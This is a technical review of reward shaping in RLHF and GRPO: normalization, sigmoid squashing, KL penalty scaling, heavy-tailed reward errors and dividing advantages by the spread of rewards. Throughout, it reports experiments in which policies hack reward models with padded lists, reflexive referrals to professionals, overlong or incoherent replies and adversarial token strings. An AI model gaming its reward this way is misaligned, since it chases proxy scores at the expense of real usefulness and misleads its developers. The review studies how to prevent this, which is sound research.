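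*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a study of PPO for chat models, examined running reward normalization as a way to stabilize training. The method subtracts the mean of past rewards, divides by their standard deviation and clips the result. Dividing alone made little difference, although Engstrom and colleagues had found it important in earlier PPO experiments on simulated robots.

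*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes reversing a sigmoid before PPO. The reward models used the sigmoid to produce scores between 0 and 1. The developers applied its inverse, the logit, which turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. This widens the gap between the last two scores from 0.009 to 2.3. They then whitened, or standardized, the results. Their stated reasons were to increase stability and to balance the reward properly against the KL penalty. Fu and colleagues, however, cite a steadier critic as a reason to apply a sigmoid, so an engineer can't choose the shape of a transformation based on a concern for stability alone.

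Normalization has since become routine. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a widely used training library, lists it among the techniques that stabilize PPO. The library can also freeze the policy at the start of training so that the critic trains first. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) standardizes rewards over each batch and gives stable gradients as its first reason for doing so.

The right statistics for normalizing rewards are less obvious when a response earns several of them. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) scores each segment of a response and argues that the mean and spread of whole-response scores don't suit segments. It instead uses a mean and standard deviation that depend on the segment's position. However, subtracting a mean from every segment's reward can change what the policy learns to optimize, because the total subtracted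 depends on how many segments the response has.

Sullivan and colleagues note that division can also magnify noise. When rewards are rare, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it exaggerates random differences between small returns. The DreamerV3 method they tested instead divides by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and only when that distance exceeds 1. GRPO has no such threshold. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same kind of group standardization as GRPO. Its adjustment changes raw rewards by at most about 0.01, but the effect on training depends on the spread of rewards within the group.

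### How a running standard deviation changes the KL penalty

With a KL penalty, dividing every score by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by it, but a running standard deviation changes during training. Suppose developers standardize the score with a running mean m and standard deviation s, and then subtract the penalty with a fixed β:

(r − m)/s − β log(π/π_ref).

Multiplying the whole expression by s doesn't change which policy is best, and it gives

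r − m − βs log(π/π_ref).

The shift by m drops out, and the effective penalty coefficient relative to the raw score is βs. If s changes during the run, the trade-off between reward and penalty changes too, even though β is fixed in the settings.

In the earlier example, three answers score 0, 2 and 6 and have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Suppose β is 0.5 and s falls from 4 to 1 as the policy's responses become more alike.

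| s | Effective coefficient βs | Answer scoring 0 | Answer scoring 2 | Answer scoring 6 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 2.29 |

The reward model and β are the same in every row, but the best policy goes from giving the top answer about half the time to giving it almost always. The penalty weakens as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on, which is when developers may need it most.

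The effective penalty can also drift upward. Suppose s is the standard deviation of all rewards since the run began, the rewards in each batch have a standard deviation of 1, and their mean climbs steadily from 0 to 6. By the end, the overall variance is 1 + 6²/12 = 4, so s has doubled from 1 to 2. The effective penalty has doubled too, even though the standard deviation within each batch stayed at 1.

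This also makes values of β hard to compare between papers. *Llama 2* used 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for its two larger ones, on whitened scores. If the whitening used each new batch's statistics, the equivalent β for raw scores changed throughout training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) kept β at 0.0001 through four rounds of training, each with a newly trained reward model. If one round's scores spread twice as widely as another's and nothing rescaled them, the same β would restrain the policy half as much.

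An engineer may want to measure β in standard deviations so that one setting works for many reward models. Computing s once and freezing it achieves this without the drift. Ziegler and colleagues' method keeps s fixed between retrainings by computing it from the original model's responses rather than the changing policy's. Dividing after subtracting the penalty also avoids the drift, because it scales the reward and the penalty by the same factor.

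Ziegler and colleagues used another method in some runs, for a different reason. Runs with the same β but different random seeds had ended at very different distances from the original model, so the team chose a target distance and let a controller raise β when the KL divergence was above the target and lower it when it was below. The controller changes β by at most 2 percent per update, so it needs at least 35 updates to compensate for a halving of s. After that, the target distance determines how far the policy moves, and the scale of the reward no longer affects which policy is best.

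## Whether squashing the reward prevents reward hacking

Training moves a policy towards the responses that its reward model scores highest, and those scores are often the least reliable. Squashing flattens the reward at high scores, and several experiments have found that this reduces reward hacking, but they don't establish why. The flatter reward may change the policy's goal so that it gains little from extreme scores. Or it may mainly help the critic, which learns more easily when returns stay within a narrow range. If so, a method like PopArt should work equally well without changing the reward.

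The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists bounded rewards with diminishing returns as one way to stop a policy from endlessly optimizing a single exploitable feature. That explanation is about the policy's goal, while Fu and colleagues give the critic a larger role in theirs.

### How a flatter reward could help without a critic

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers a reward model that ranks ordinary responses correctly but reverses the order of some top share of responses. The true quality of the reference model's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under a KL penalty, errors at the top do the most damage because the weight e^(r/β) is largest there.

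Suppose the reward model ranks the top half of responses in reverse order, so its highest score goes to a response with a true quality just above 0.5. The table gives the average true quality of the best policy for this score and of the best policy for the same score capped at 0.5, above which the ranking is unreliable.

| β | Score as it is | Score capped at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.50 | 0.50 |
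| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

In this calculation, which uses no critic, quality under the uncapped score rises and then falls as the penalty weakens, as is usual in reward hacking. The cap prevents the fall because the policy no longer gains reward by favoring one top-half response over another.

The cap works by creating ties. A strictly increasing squash can delay hacking, but it keeps the wrong order, so with a small enough β the policy still ends at a quality of 0.5. The remedy in *Chasing the Tail* is therefore a better reward model. Ranking just the top 10 percent of responses correctly is enough to bring the win rate close to the best possible at moderate KL divergence.

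*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) also attributes the benefit of squashing to a change in the policy's objective. It models the choice of reward as a game in which the designer moves first and the KL-penalized policy responds. It concludes that, in this game, training directly on the learned reward is suboptimal and the best reward to give the policy has a threshold structure.

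### The log-sigmoid at equal distances from the reference

The first substantial test with PPO was *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). It used a small Google model, PaLM-2-XXS, as the policy and 220-million-parameter T5-base networks as reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Each reward model was trained on half of its dataset of human comparisons. The other half supplied prompts for PPO, which ran for 20,000 steps.

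The paper reports each run at six to eight strengths of the KL penalty, β. For helpfulness, β ran from about 0.09 to 0.29 with the raw reward and from 0.02 to 0.14 with the centered log-sigmoid. Varying β made it possible to compare policies that had moved equally far from the reference model.

Two models evaluated the policies. One was a larger T5 model trained on the same human comparisons, and the other was a PaLM-2 model that chose the better of two responses. The log-sigmoid policies won more often than the raw-reward policies at every distance, according to both evaluators.

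The log-sigmoid policies also used fewer shortcuts. Policies trained on the raw helpfulness reward increasingly wrote lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness reward kept telling users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional. Both patterns were much weaker with the transformed reward. At a similar KL divergence, the log-sigmoid policies produced fewer responses with very high or very low scores.

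Part of the gain in win rate may be unrelated to hacking. Optimizing the raw reward gives the highest average raw reward at a given KL divergence, but the evaluations counted wins regardless of margin. The log-sigmoid rewards the probability of beating a reference response, which is closer to what the evaluators counted, so it could raise the win rate even with a perfect reward model. The results on shortcuts are better evidence of reduced hacking.

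The critic explanation does not easily explain the paper's ablation, in which neither centering nor the log-sigmoid helped on its own. Centering removes differences between prompts that the critic would otherwise have to learn, and the log-sigmoid caps the reward even without centering, so the critic explanation suggests that each should have helped alone. The goal explanation fits better, because without centering the log-sigmoid flattens at the same score for every prompt, which is too high for some and too low for others.

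The paper also tested best-of-k sampling, with k up to 191, on the sum of the two rewards. Squashing a single reward can't affect which response is selected, but squashing two rewards before adding them can change which response has the highest total. The squashed sum did better in this test and in PPO runs that stayed near the reference model, where there was little hacking to prevent. In these cases the benefit came from combining the rewards differently.

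Balashankar and colleagues tested another bounded reward, a response's quantile among 100 reference responses. PPO with this reward achieved higher win rates than PPO with the raw score at comparable KL divergences on helpfulness and harmlessness. They suggest that the quantile reward could also mitigate reward hacking, but the comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect.

### Eight ways of handling one reward

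Fu and colleagues compared more methods. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward model agreed with the recorded preference in about 70 percent of test comparisons. Their own method, Preference as Reward, averages the sigmoid of the response's lead over several reference responses:

r_new = average of σ( r − r_ref ).

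The default was ten reference responses per prompt, though one worked about as well. The squashed reward estimates the probability that the reward model would prefer the new response to one from the initial model.

The table shows the policies' results after one pass through the data. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared their responses with the initial model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark and graded them from 0 to 10 on MT-Bench. The win rate includes a correction for response length.

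| Reward | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 50.0 | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | 0.1 | 2008 | 1.93 |
| Standardized | 0.03 | 3183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped | 0.0 | 3096 | 1.26 |
| Min-max | 67.0 | 1159 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 1556 | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid of centered reward | 70.8 | 1207 | 5.06 |

PPO without reward shaping failed completely. In one example, a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, and the policy replied with an incoherent string of technical and cosmic words. Three other methods changed the reward model instead of transforming its scores. Averaging the weights of five reward models led to a win rate of 60.7 percent. Adding a regularization term to the reward model's training led to a final win rate of 0, as did giving the reward model a separate output for length.

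Standardization failed to prevent reward hacking, even though it gives the critic returns with a steady mean and spread, which should have helped if badly scaled returns were the main cause. Clipping also failed, possibly because its ceiling rises with the policy's average score.

Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score so far and divides by the range of scores so far. At any moment this is a positive affine transformation, so it has no curvature, yet it came within 4 points of the sigmoid. A likely reason is its effect on the KL penalty, whose coefficient β was only 0.005. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a range of 10, standardization acts like a β of 0.01 on the raw score, and min-max scaling acts like a β of 0.05. If the policy finds responses with record scores, the range widens and the effective penalty grows.

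### Ceilings, penalties and the place where the curve flattens

Two other tests support the idea that much of the benefit comes from restraining the policy. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1, without any squashing, lowered the reward model's score and improved the win rate. Capping the reward at a fixed maximum, such as 5, had a similar effect. Fu and colleagues present both as evidence for bounded rewards, but a larger β leaves the reward unbounded and changes how the policy's goal weighs reward against the KL penalty.

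Their comparison of S-shaped functions is more informative because all of them are bounded and give the critic returns in a similar range. Centered versions consistently won more often than uncentered ones. A sigmoid shifted to the right, σ(3(x − 3)), where x is the lead over the reference response, did poorly early on and led to reward hacking later.

The reward model's errors may explain why the shift matters. Its preference for the policy's response tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.39 points, and was too high beyond that. A policy that starts level with the reference response and trains on the plain sigmoid can raise its reward from 0.5 to 0.8 before that point, and by at most another 0.2 after it. With the shifted sigmoid, the reward at that point is only 0.008, so 99 percent of the possible gain lies where the scores are unreliable. A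 bound alone therefore doesn't prevent hacking, because the curve also has to flatten before the scores become unreliable.

Curvature also seemed to matter more in longer training. In a second pass through the data, win rates fell with min-max scaling and with averaged reward models but stayed high with the centered sigmoid. Min-max scaling increases the reward at a constant rate as the score rises, while the sigmoid increases it by less and less.

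### What the variance theorem explains

The main theoretical argument for a steadier critic is a bound on the variance of returns. If every token's reward lies between −1 and 1, the return can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) in size. A quantity confined to an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4, so

Var(G) ≤ 1/(1 − γ)².

Fu and colleagues trained with γ = 0.999, which makes the variance bound 1,000,000. Even an unshaped reward could satisfy it, since a raw score with a standard deviation of 3 has a variance of only 9. The bound is loose because it allows for a reward near 1 at every token, while in practice the score comes only at the end. A final score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25 whatever the discount factor, but this is also true of the shifted sigmoid, which led to hacking.

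They also observed a smaller, steadier critic loss with their method. Some of this follows from the smaller scale of the returns. If returns shrink by a factor of 10, a critic with the same relative accuracy has a squared error 100 times smaller. Dividing the squared error by the variance of the returns would show whether the critic predicted better.

### Hacking and collapse

The clearest evidence for the critic comes from runs in which the reward model's score fell along with quality. In those runs, training failed even at the goal it was given, so a different goal isn't needed to explain the drop in quality.

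Fu and colleagues saw both reward hacking and this kind of collapse when they trained four base models on a dataset of helpful dialogues, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Unshaped PPO on Gemma2-9B hacked the reward between about 1,500 and 2,500 steps. Soon afterwards the score collapsed and the win rate fell to zero. Llama3.1-8B did much the same, while Gemma2-2B hacked the reward without collapsing. The centered sigmoid kept training stable on all three. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with or without the sigmoid.

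They then used two other algorithms. A2C, an older method with a critic, collapsed on both Gemma models with the unshaped reward and on neither with the sigmoid. GRPO, which has no critic, never collapsed. Its results differed between models:

| Base model, trained with GRPO | Unshaped reward | Sigmoid of centered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Stable, mild late divergence | Stable, mild late divergence |
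| Gemma2-9B | Mild late hacking | Mild late hacking |
| Llama3.1-8B | Win rate falls from 68% to 52% | Hacking continues, win rate ends near 62% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Win rate reaches 84% | Win rate reaches 81% |

Collapse did not occur under GRPO, which has no critic, and this supports the view that an unstable critic causes it. With Llama, the sigmoid reduced hacking by about 10 percentage points even though there was no critic to stabilize, which suggests that it changed what the policy optimizes.

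Fu and colleagues argue that the smaller effect under GRPO supports the critic explanation, but GRPO also undoes part of the squashing. Suppose five responses score 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 points above the reference. The sigmoid compresses their rewards into a range of 0.018, so in PPO the KL penalty easily outweighs the differences between them. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation and applies the penalty separately. The best response gets an advantage of +0.82 after squashing, compared with +1.41 for the raw scores, so training still pushes the policy strongly toward it. The goal explanation therefore also predicts a smaller effect under GRPO.

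Squashing the reward mainly gives an engineer more time to stop training while the policy is still good. In an unshaped run, the policy often becomes good and then deteriorates, while in a squashed run it stays near its peak for longer. Squashing did little to improve the win rate of the best checkpoint, which Fu and colleagues list among the method's limitations.

Most of these results rely on language models as judges. In the one human check, two of the paper's authors judged 200 comparisons from the Gemma2-2B run with the sigmoid. One chose the trained policy in 70 percent of cases and the other in 71.5 percent, compared with 68.5 percent for GPT-5-nano. Each agreed with GPT-5-nano on about three quarters of the examples. This supports the judge's overall win rate for that run, but the two didn't check the unshaped runs, where the responses were strangest.

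### Two verdicts on the log-sigmoid

In the 2024 paper, the log-sigmoid beat the raw reward at every distance. Fu and colleagues later reported that it didn't prevent reward hacking, but the two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. In the later experiments, the log-sigmoid still had a length-corrected win rate of 47.6 percent, against 0.1 percent for the raw reward. Without the correction, its win rate was 53.8 percent, and it beat the initial model on MT-Bench.

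The set-ups differ most obviously in the strength of the KL penalty. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* used β values for the log-sigmoid that were 4 to 28 times the 0.005 in the later comparison. If the penalty is weak enough, the policy still optimizes for differences that the squashing was meant to remove. For example, the two earlier responses that beat the reference 99 and 99.9 percent of the time have log-sigmoid rewards that differ by only 0.009. That difference makes the best policy favour the second response by a factor of 1.07 at β = 0.14, and by a factor of 6.1 at β = 0.005.

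The 2024 policies could write at most 256 tokens, which limited how far they could exploit a reward model's bias toward long answers. The number of samples can't explain the difference, since the 2024 runs used 640,000 responses (20,000 steps with batches of 32) and the later ones made a single pass over 33,000 prompts.

In the later comparison, the log-sigmoid was also at a disadvantage because its curve flattened at a higher raw score. Its reference score was the 85th percentile of the initial model's scores, while the sigmoid's reference scores came from ordinary samples. Suppose the 85th percentile lies 2 points above an ordinary sample. For a response 4 points above that sample, reward rises at a rate of 0.119 per point of raw score under the log-sigmoid and 0.018 under the sigmoid, a nearly sevenfold difference. Running the log-sigmoid with a lower reference score and a stronger penalty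 would show how much of its failure came from the settings.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A bounded reward has one advantage that doesn't depend on the critic. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied rewards that equal true usefulness plus an error. They found that whether a KL penalty protects against the error depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0.

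Suppose the reference model's chance of a score above x is 1/x³. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1 percent of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy that instead produces responses scoring above a million, once in every 100,000 responses, also gains at least 10 points, but at a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. By using ever rarer and higher-scoring responses, a policy can gain any amount of average reward with almost no KL penalty.

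If the chance of exceeding x is instead e^(−x), the same two changes each produce a KL divergence of about 10, so looking for rarer responses doesn't reduce the divergence.

When the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference model, yet are no more useful than it. The theorem proves that these policies exist, but whether training finds them depends on how the training proceeds. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, the KL penalty works, and the usefulness of the best policy grows without limit as β falls towards zero.

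Bounding each response's reward removes the problem. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, raising the average of a reward between 0 and 1 by 0.3 requires a KL divergence of at least 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, however rare the responses are. Kwa and colleagues point out that squashing only the average reward does not solve the problem, because a rare enormous score can still dominate the average.

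But heavy tails don't seem to cause the hacking that researchers usually see. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one they found 1 percent of the time would raise average reward by less than 0.03 but require a KL divergence of 13, because the sequence was so improbable. Bounding the reward also doesn't remove the cause they suspect for ordinary overoptimization, which is that the errors depend on usefulness, so the features that raise the score also make responses worse.

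Bounding the reward can also introduce an error. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with clipped rewards is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Making the tails heavier without changing the order

The opposite of squashing provides another test. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, stretched the scores of a reward model with

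r_new = sign(r) |r|^κ,

for κ = 1, 6, 8 and 10. This function is strictly increasing, so the ranking stays the same. At κ = 8, scores of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 become 0.004, 1, 256 and 6,561.

One experiment used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for up to 1,500 steps, with a small reward model for training and a stronger one for evaluation. With a KL penalty and κ above 1, the small reward model's score kept rising while the stronger one's rose and then collapsed. The order of the responses was the same in every run and there was no critic, so the spacing of the rewards alone changed how badly the policy hacked its reward model.

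The mechanism may differ from the one in the theorem. GRPO's usual standardization caps advantages in a group of four at √3, or about 1.73, so a huge score can't produce a huge update. It can still change which responses the update reinforces. Scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5 give advantages of 1.39, 0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. At κ = 8, the advantages become 1.73, −0.57, −0.58 and −0.58. The second-best response now has almost the same negative advantage as the worst, and the policy learns mainly from whichever response has the most extreme score.

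Replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which punishes large increases in a response's probability more severely, mostly prevented the collapse. For a Rényi divergence of order α > 1, the best policy within a fixed distance of the reference model is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) (r(y) − t)^(1/(α − 1)) for r(y) > t, and 0 otherwise,

where t is a threshold that depends on the prompt. A KL-penalized policy would have the same form if its reward were a multiple of log(r − t). So the change of penalty amounts to squashing the reward logarithmically, and it reduced hacking in an algorithm without a critic.

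Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy to attack a reward model directly with meaningless token sequences. As the policy's score on the target model climbed, its score on a second reward model rose and then fell with a KL penalty, but levelled off with the Rényi penalty. All of these evaluations relied on other reward models. The experiments tested only stretching, with κ of 1 or more. A run with κ = 0.5 would show whether squashing helps in the same set-up.

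### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The evidence so far suggests that the critic accounts for much of the collapse and that the goal accounts for much of the hacking before it. PPO experiments with a plain critic can't settle this, because squashing changes both at once. Four runs could separate them:

| Run | If the critic causes hacking | If the goal causes hacking |
|---|---|---|
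| Raw reward, ordinary critic | Hacks | Hacks |
| Centered sigmoid, ordinary critic | Doesn't hack | Doesn't hack |
| Raw reward, critic with PopArt | Doesn't hack | Hacks |
| Centered sigmoid and KL penalty, both multiplied by a constant | Hacks | Doesn't hack |

The third run keeps the original goal and makes the critic's task easier. The fourth run changes the goal and makes the critic's task harder. With standardized advantages, the constant affects neither the best policy nor the policy's update. It affects only the critic, which must fit larger returns that should vary as much as the raw ones.

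The runs would need several values of β so that one could compare policies at equal distances from the reference model. They should also record collapse separately from hacking. Neither PPO study included the third or fourth run.

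## Whether dividing by the spread of rewards changes the goal

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so every group of responses has the same spread of advantages, whether its rewards differ by a lot or a little, unless they are all equal. This undid part of the squashing in Fu and colleagues' experiments. The division also has an effect when the only rewards are 0 and 1, because their standard deviation depends on the success rate p. Some researchers conclude that the division changes the goal, since it makes progress on some prompts count for more than the same progress on others. Others see it as a rule for choosing step sizes that helps training reach the original goal sooner.

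### What a gain in success rate is worth

With 0/1 rewards, an objective h(p) weights a small gain in p by the slope h′(p). The table compares three objectives, using the limit of very large groups for GRPO.

| Objective | Weight | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain success rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10.05 | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Log | 1/p | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

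Changing the learning rate can offset any factor shared by a whole row, so only the ratios within a row matter. GRPO gives a gain from 10 to 11 percent, or from 90 to 91 percent, about 1.7 times the weight of a gain from 50 to 51 percent. The log objective gives a gain at 10 percent five times the weight of one at 50 percent, but gives a gain at 90 percent only about half that of one at 50 percent.

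A prompt with a large weight can still get a small update, because a change to the network barely moves p when p is close to 0 or 1. If a prompt has one parameter, the log-odds of a correct answer, then the slope of p is p(1 − p), and the average update is the objective's weight times this slope. The plain objective's update on a prompt with p at 10 percent is 36 percent as large as on a prompt with p at 50 percent. The figure is 60 percent for GRPO and 180 percent for the log objective. GRPO therefore still moves middling prompts the most, but by a smaller margin than the plain objective does.

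*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves an exact version of this for a single group. GRPO's update equals the group's standard deviation times a direction, which is the average ∇log π of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones. If the rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation, the same direction is multiplied by the variance instead. When the number of correct answers in a group of eight drops from four to one, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.33, while the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.11.

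### Evidence that the weights change what a model learns

The same paper estimated the effect using Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. It counted a prompt as extreme if the model's success rate was below 10 percent or above 90 percent. In very large groups, extreme prompts would account for 13.9 percent of the total gradient without dividing by the spread and 24.7 percent with it. The shift is smaller in practice because small groups for extreme prompts often contain only right or only wrong answers, and such groups produce no update under either rule. With eight answers per prompt, 44 percent of all prompts would produce no update.

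A simulation then followed 6,000 prompts for 150 steps, using groups of eight and starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. Extreme prompts received 17.0 percent of the gradient with the division and 14.3 percent without it. The quarter of prompts that started hardest reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

This gap may partly reflect learning speed. The standard deviation of 0/1 rewards never exceeds 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update, and GRPO would progress faster on every prompt at the same learning rate. Each simulated prompt also had its own parameter, so progress on one never reduced performance on another. Given enough steps, both rules would solve all the prompts.

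*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* offers better evidence, because it changes the weights on purpose and tests the result on real models. Its method, MaxRL, divides by the group's mean reward instead of the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / mean.

If one of 16 answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 15 and each wrong answer gets −1, compared with 3.87 and −0.26 under GRPO. If 15 are correct, each of them gets 0.07 and the wrong answer gets −1, compared with 0.26 and −3.87.

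The paper derives this rule from a series for the logarithm:

log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ].

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail, so raising log p means raising pass@k for every k, each weighted by 1/k. Training on the plain success rate keeps only the first term. With N answers per prompt, MaxRL's average update follows the first N − 1 terms. Extra samples bring MaxRL's objective closer to log p, as they do with rejection sampling, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

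Image classification allowed a direct check, because ordinary supervised training can maximize log p exactly. On ImageNet, MaxRL came close to the supervised result when it had enough samples. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from its low starting success rate, even with many samples per image.

The next test used a small network of about 3 million parameters and a million different mazes. MaxRL beat the plain objective with 128 samples per maze while using only 4, and beat GRPO with 128 while using 16. In another test, a 360-million-parameter language model trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for up to 50 passes through the data. GRPO and the plain objective peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL was slower at first, but it overtook both at around 30 passes and ended higher.

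The paper's larger experiment trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics prompts for 1,000 steps, with 16 answers per prompt. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, its pass@k was higher than that of both the GRPO model and the base model. When a perfect checker could pick out a correct answer, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to do equally well.

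A larger step size doesn't easily explain the GSM8K result, because a larger step should have made MaxRL faster at the start. The results therefore support the claim that per-prompt weights affect what a model learns. They are weaker evidence about the effect of GRPO's division, which gives hard prompts much less extra weight than MaxRL does and also raises the weight of easy ones.

### The case for a step-size rule

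A gradient gives the slope only at the current parameters, so a long step can overshoot if the slope changes quickly nearby. The step size recommended in optimization theory is therefore 1/L, where L is an upper bound on the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. In the one-parameter example, the slope of p changes at the rate p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is almost zero when p is near 0 or 1, so longer steps are safe on such prompts.

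Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, extended this argument to policies with many parameters. They proved that, over a neighbourhood wide enough to contain a whole update, the curvature of a prompt's success rate is at most a constant times √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by the standard deviation gives a step that suits this limit. They also proved a bound proportional to p(1 − p), which alone might suggest dividing by the variance, but it holds only at a single point, and an update moves the policy to places where the curvature may be greater.

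Their theorem compares guarantees on how quickly training approaches a point where the gradient vanishes. GRPO's guarantee is better than REINFORCE's if

C = 2.5 × (average standard deviation over prompts and steps)

is below 1. If every prompt stayed at p = 0.5, C would be 1.25 and GRPO would have no advantage. At p = 0.1 it would be 0.75. In their training runs, C ended between 0.28 and 0.47. A better guarantee doesn't prove that training is faster by the same factor, since both guarantees may be loose.

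The proof assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct response, that the algorithm uses the exact gradient and success rate, and that the policy is log-linear, meaning that each response's score before normalization is a weighted sum of fixed features. It also assumes that different prompts have orthogonal features, so an update for one prompt doesn't affect another.

Ge and colleagues tested parts of this account on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The correlation between reward variance and an estimate of curvature was 0.41 when they measured both at the same checkpoint, but almost zero at different checkpoints. The gradients of different prompts were nearly orthogonal at the start of training but became more coupled later.

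### How one formula can do both

GRPO's average update for a prompt is η∇p/√(p(1 − p)), where η is the learning rate and p is the success rate. One can read this as a step of size η/√(p(1 − p)) on p, or as a step of size η on 2 arcsin(√p). With a single prompt, no experiment could distinguish these readings, because they describe the same updates towards the same endpoint.

Dividing by the spread of rewards can change the goal when an update helps one prompt and hurts another. Suppose an update raises one prompt's success rate from 10 to 11 percent and lowers another's from 50 to 48.5 percent. Average success falls, but GRPO weights the 1-point gain by 3.33 and the 1.5-point loss by 2. The weighted gain of 3.33 exceeds the weighted loss of 3, so the update counts as an improvement under GRPO. Changing the learning rate for both prompts together cannot reverse this. The theorem can treat the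 division purely as a step size because its orthogonality assumption rules out such conflicts.

Ge and colleagues also designed a variant, IS-GRPO, that divides by the standard deviation as GRPO does but picks each prompt with a probability proportional to that standard deviation. For two prompts with success rates of 50 and 10 percent, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so IS-GRPO picks them 62.5 and 37.5 percent of the time. Multiplying these probabilities by GRPO's weights of 2 and 3.33 gives 1.25 for both prompts. Because the prompts count equally on average, the average update points towards a higher plain success rate, while each step keeps GRPO's adaptive size. The guarantee for this variant doesn't require the prompts to be orthogonal.

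### When the division helps

The effect of dividing by the spread of rewards depends as much on the quality of the reward as on the difficulty of the prompts. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model's score as true quality plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. On one prompt, the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1, so their scores have a standard deviation of 1.04. On another, the answers are almost equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so their scores have a standard deviation of 0.32. GRPO scales both groups to a standard deviation of 1, which more than triples the relative influence of the second prompt, where noise accounts for 90 percent of the variance in scores.

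In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note that in groups of two, the extreme case, dividing by the spread of rewards keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. Scores of 5.01 and 5.00 produce the same update as scores of 9 and 1.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of noise by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with scores from a reward model. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 mathematics problems with 0/1 rewards. Ge and colleagues used 0/1 rewards throughout. All these runs used groups of eight, and both versions in each row subtract the group's mean.

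| Study | Reward | Model | Test | With division (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Reward model | Llama, 8B | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 48.7 | 52.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Reward model | Llama, 8B | Arena-Hard, creative writing win rate | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Li and colleagues | 0/1 | Qwen3, 4B | Four mathematics competitions, one attempt | 23.4 | 23.5 |
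| Ge and colleagues | 0/1 | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | GSM8K, easy problems | 97.2 | 95.1 |
| Ge and colleagues | 0/1 | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | GSM8K, hard problems | 87.1 | 84.2 |
| Ge and colleagues | 0/1 | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | MATH, level 2 | 58.3 | 54.1 |
| Ge and colleagues | 0/1 | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | MATH, training problems | 85.9 | 86.1 |

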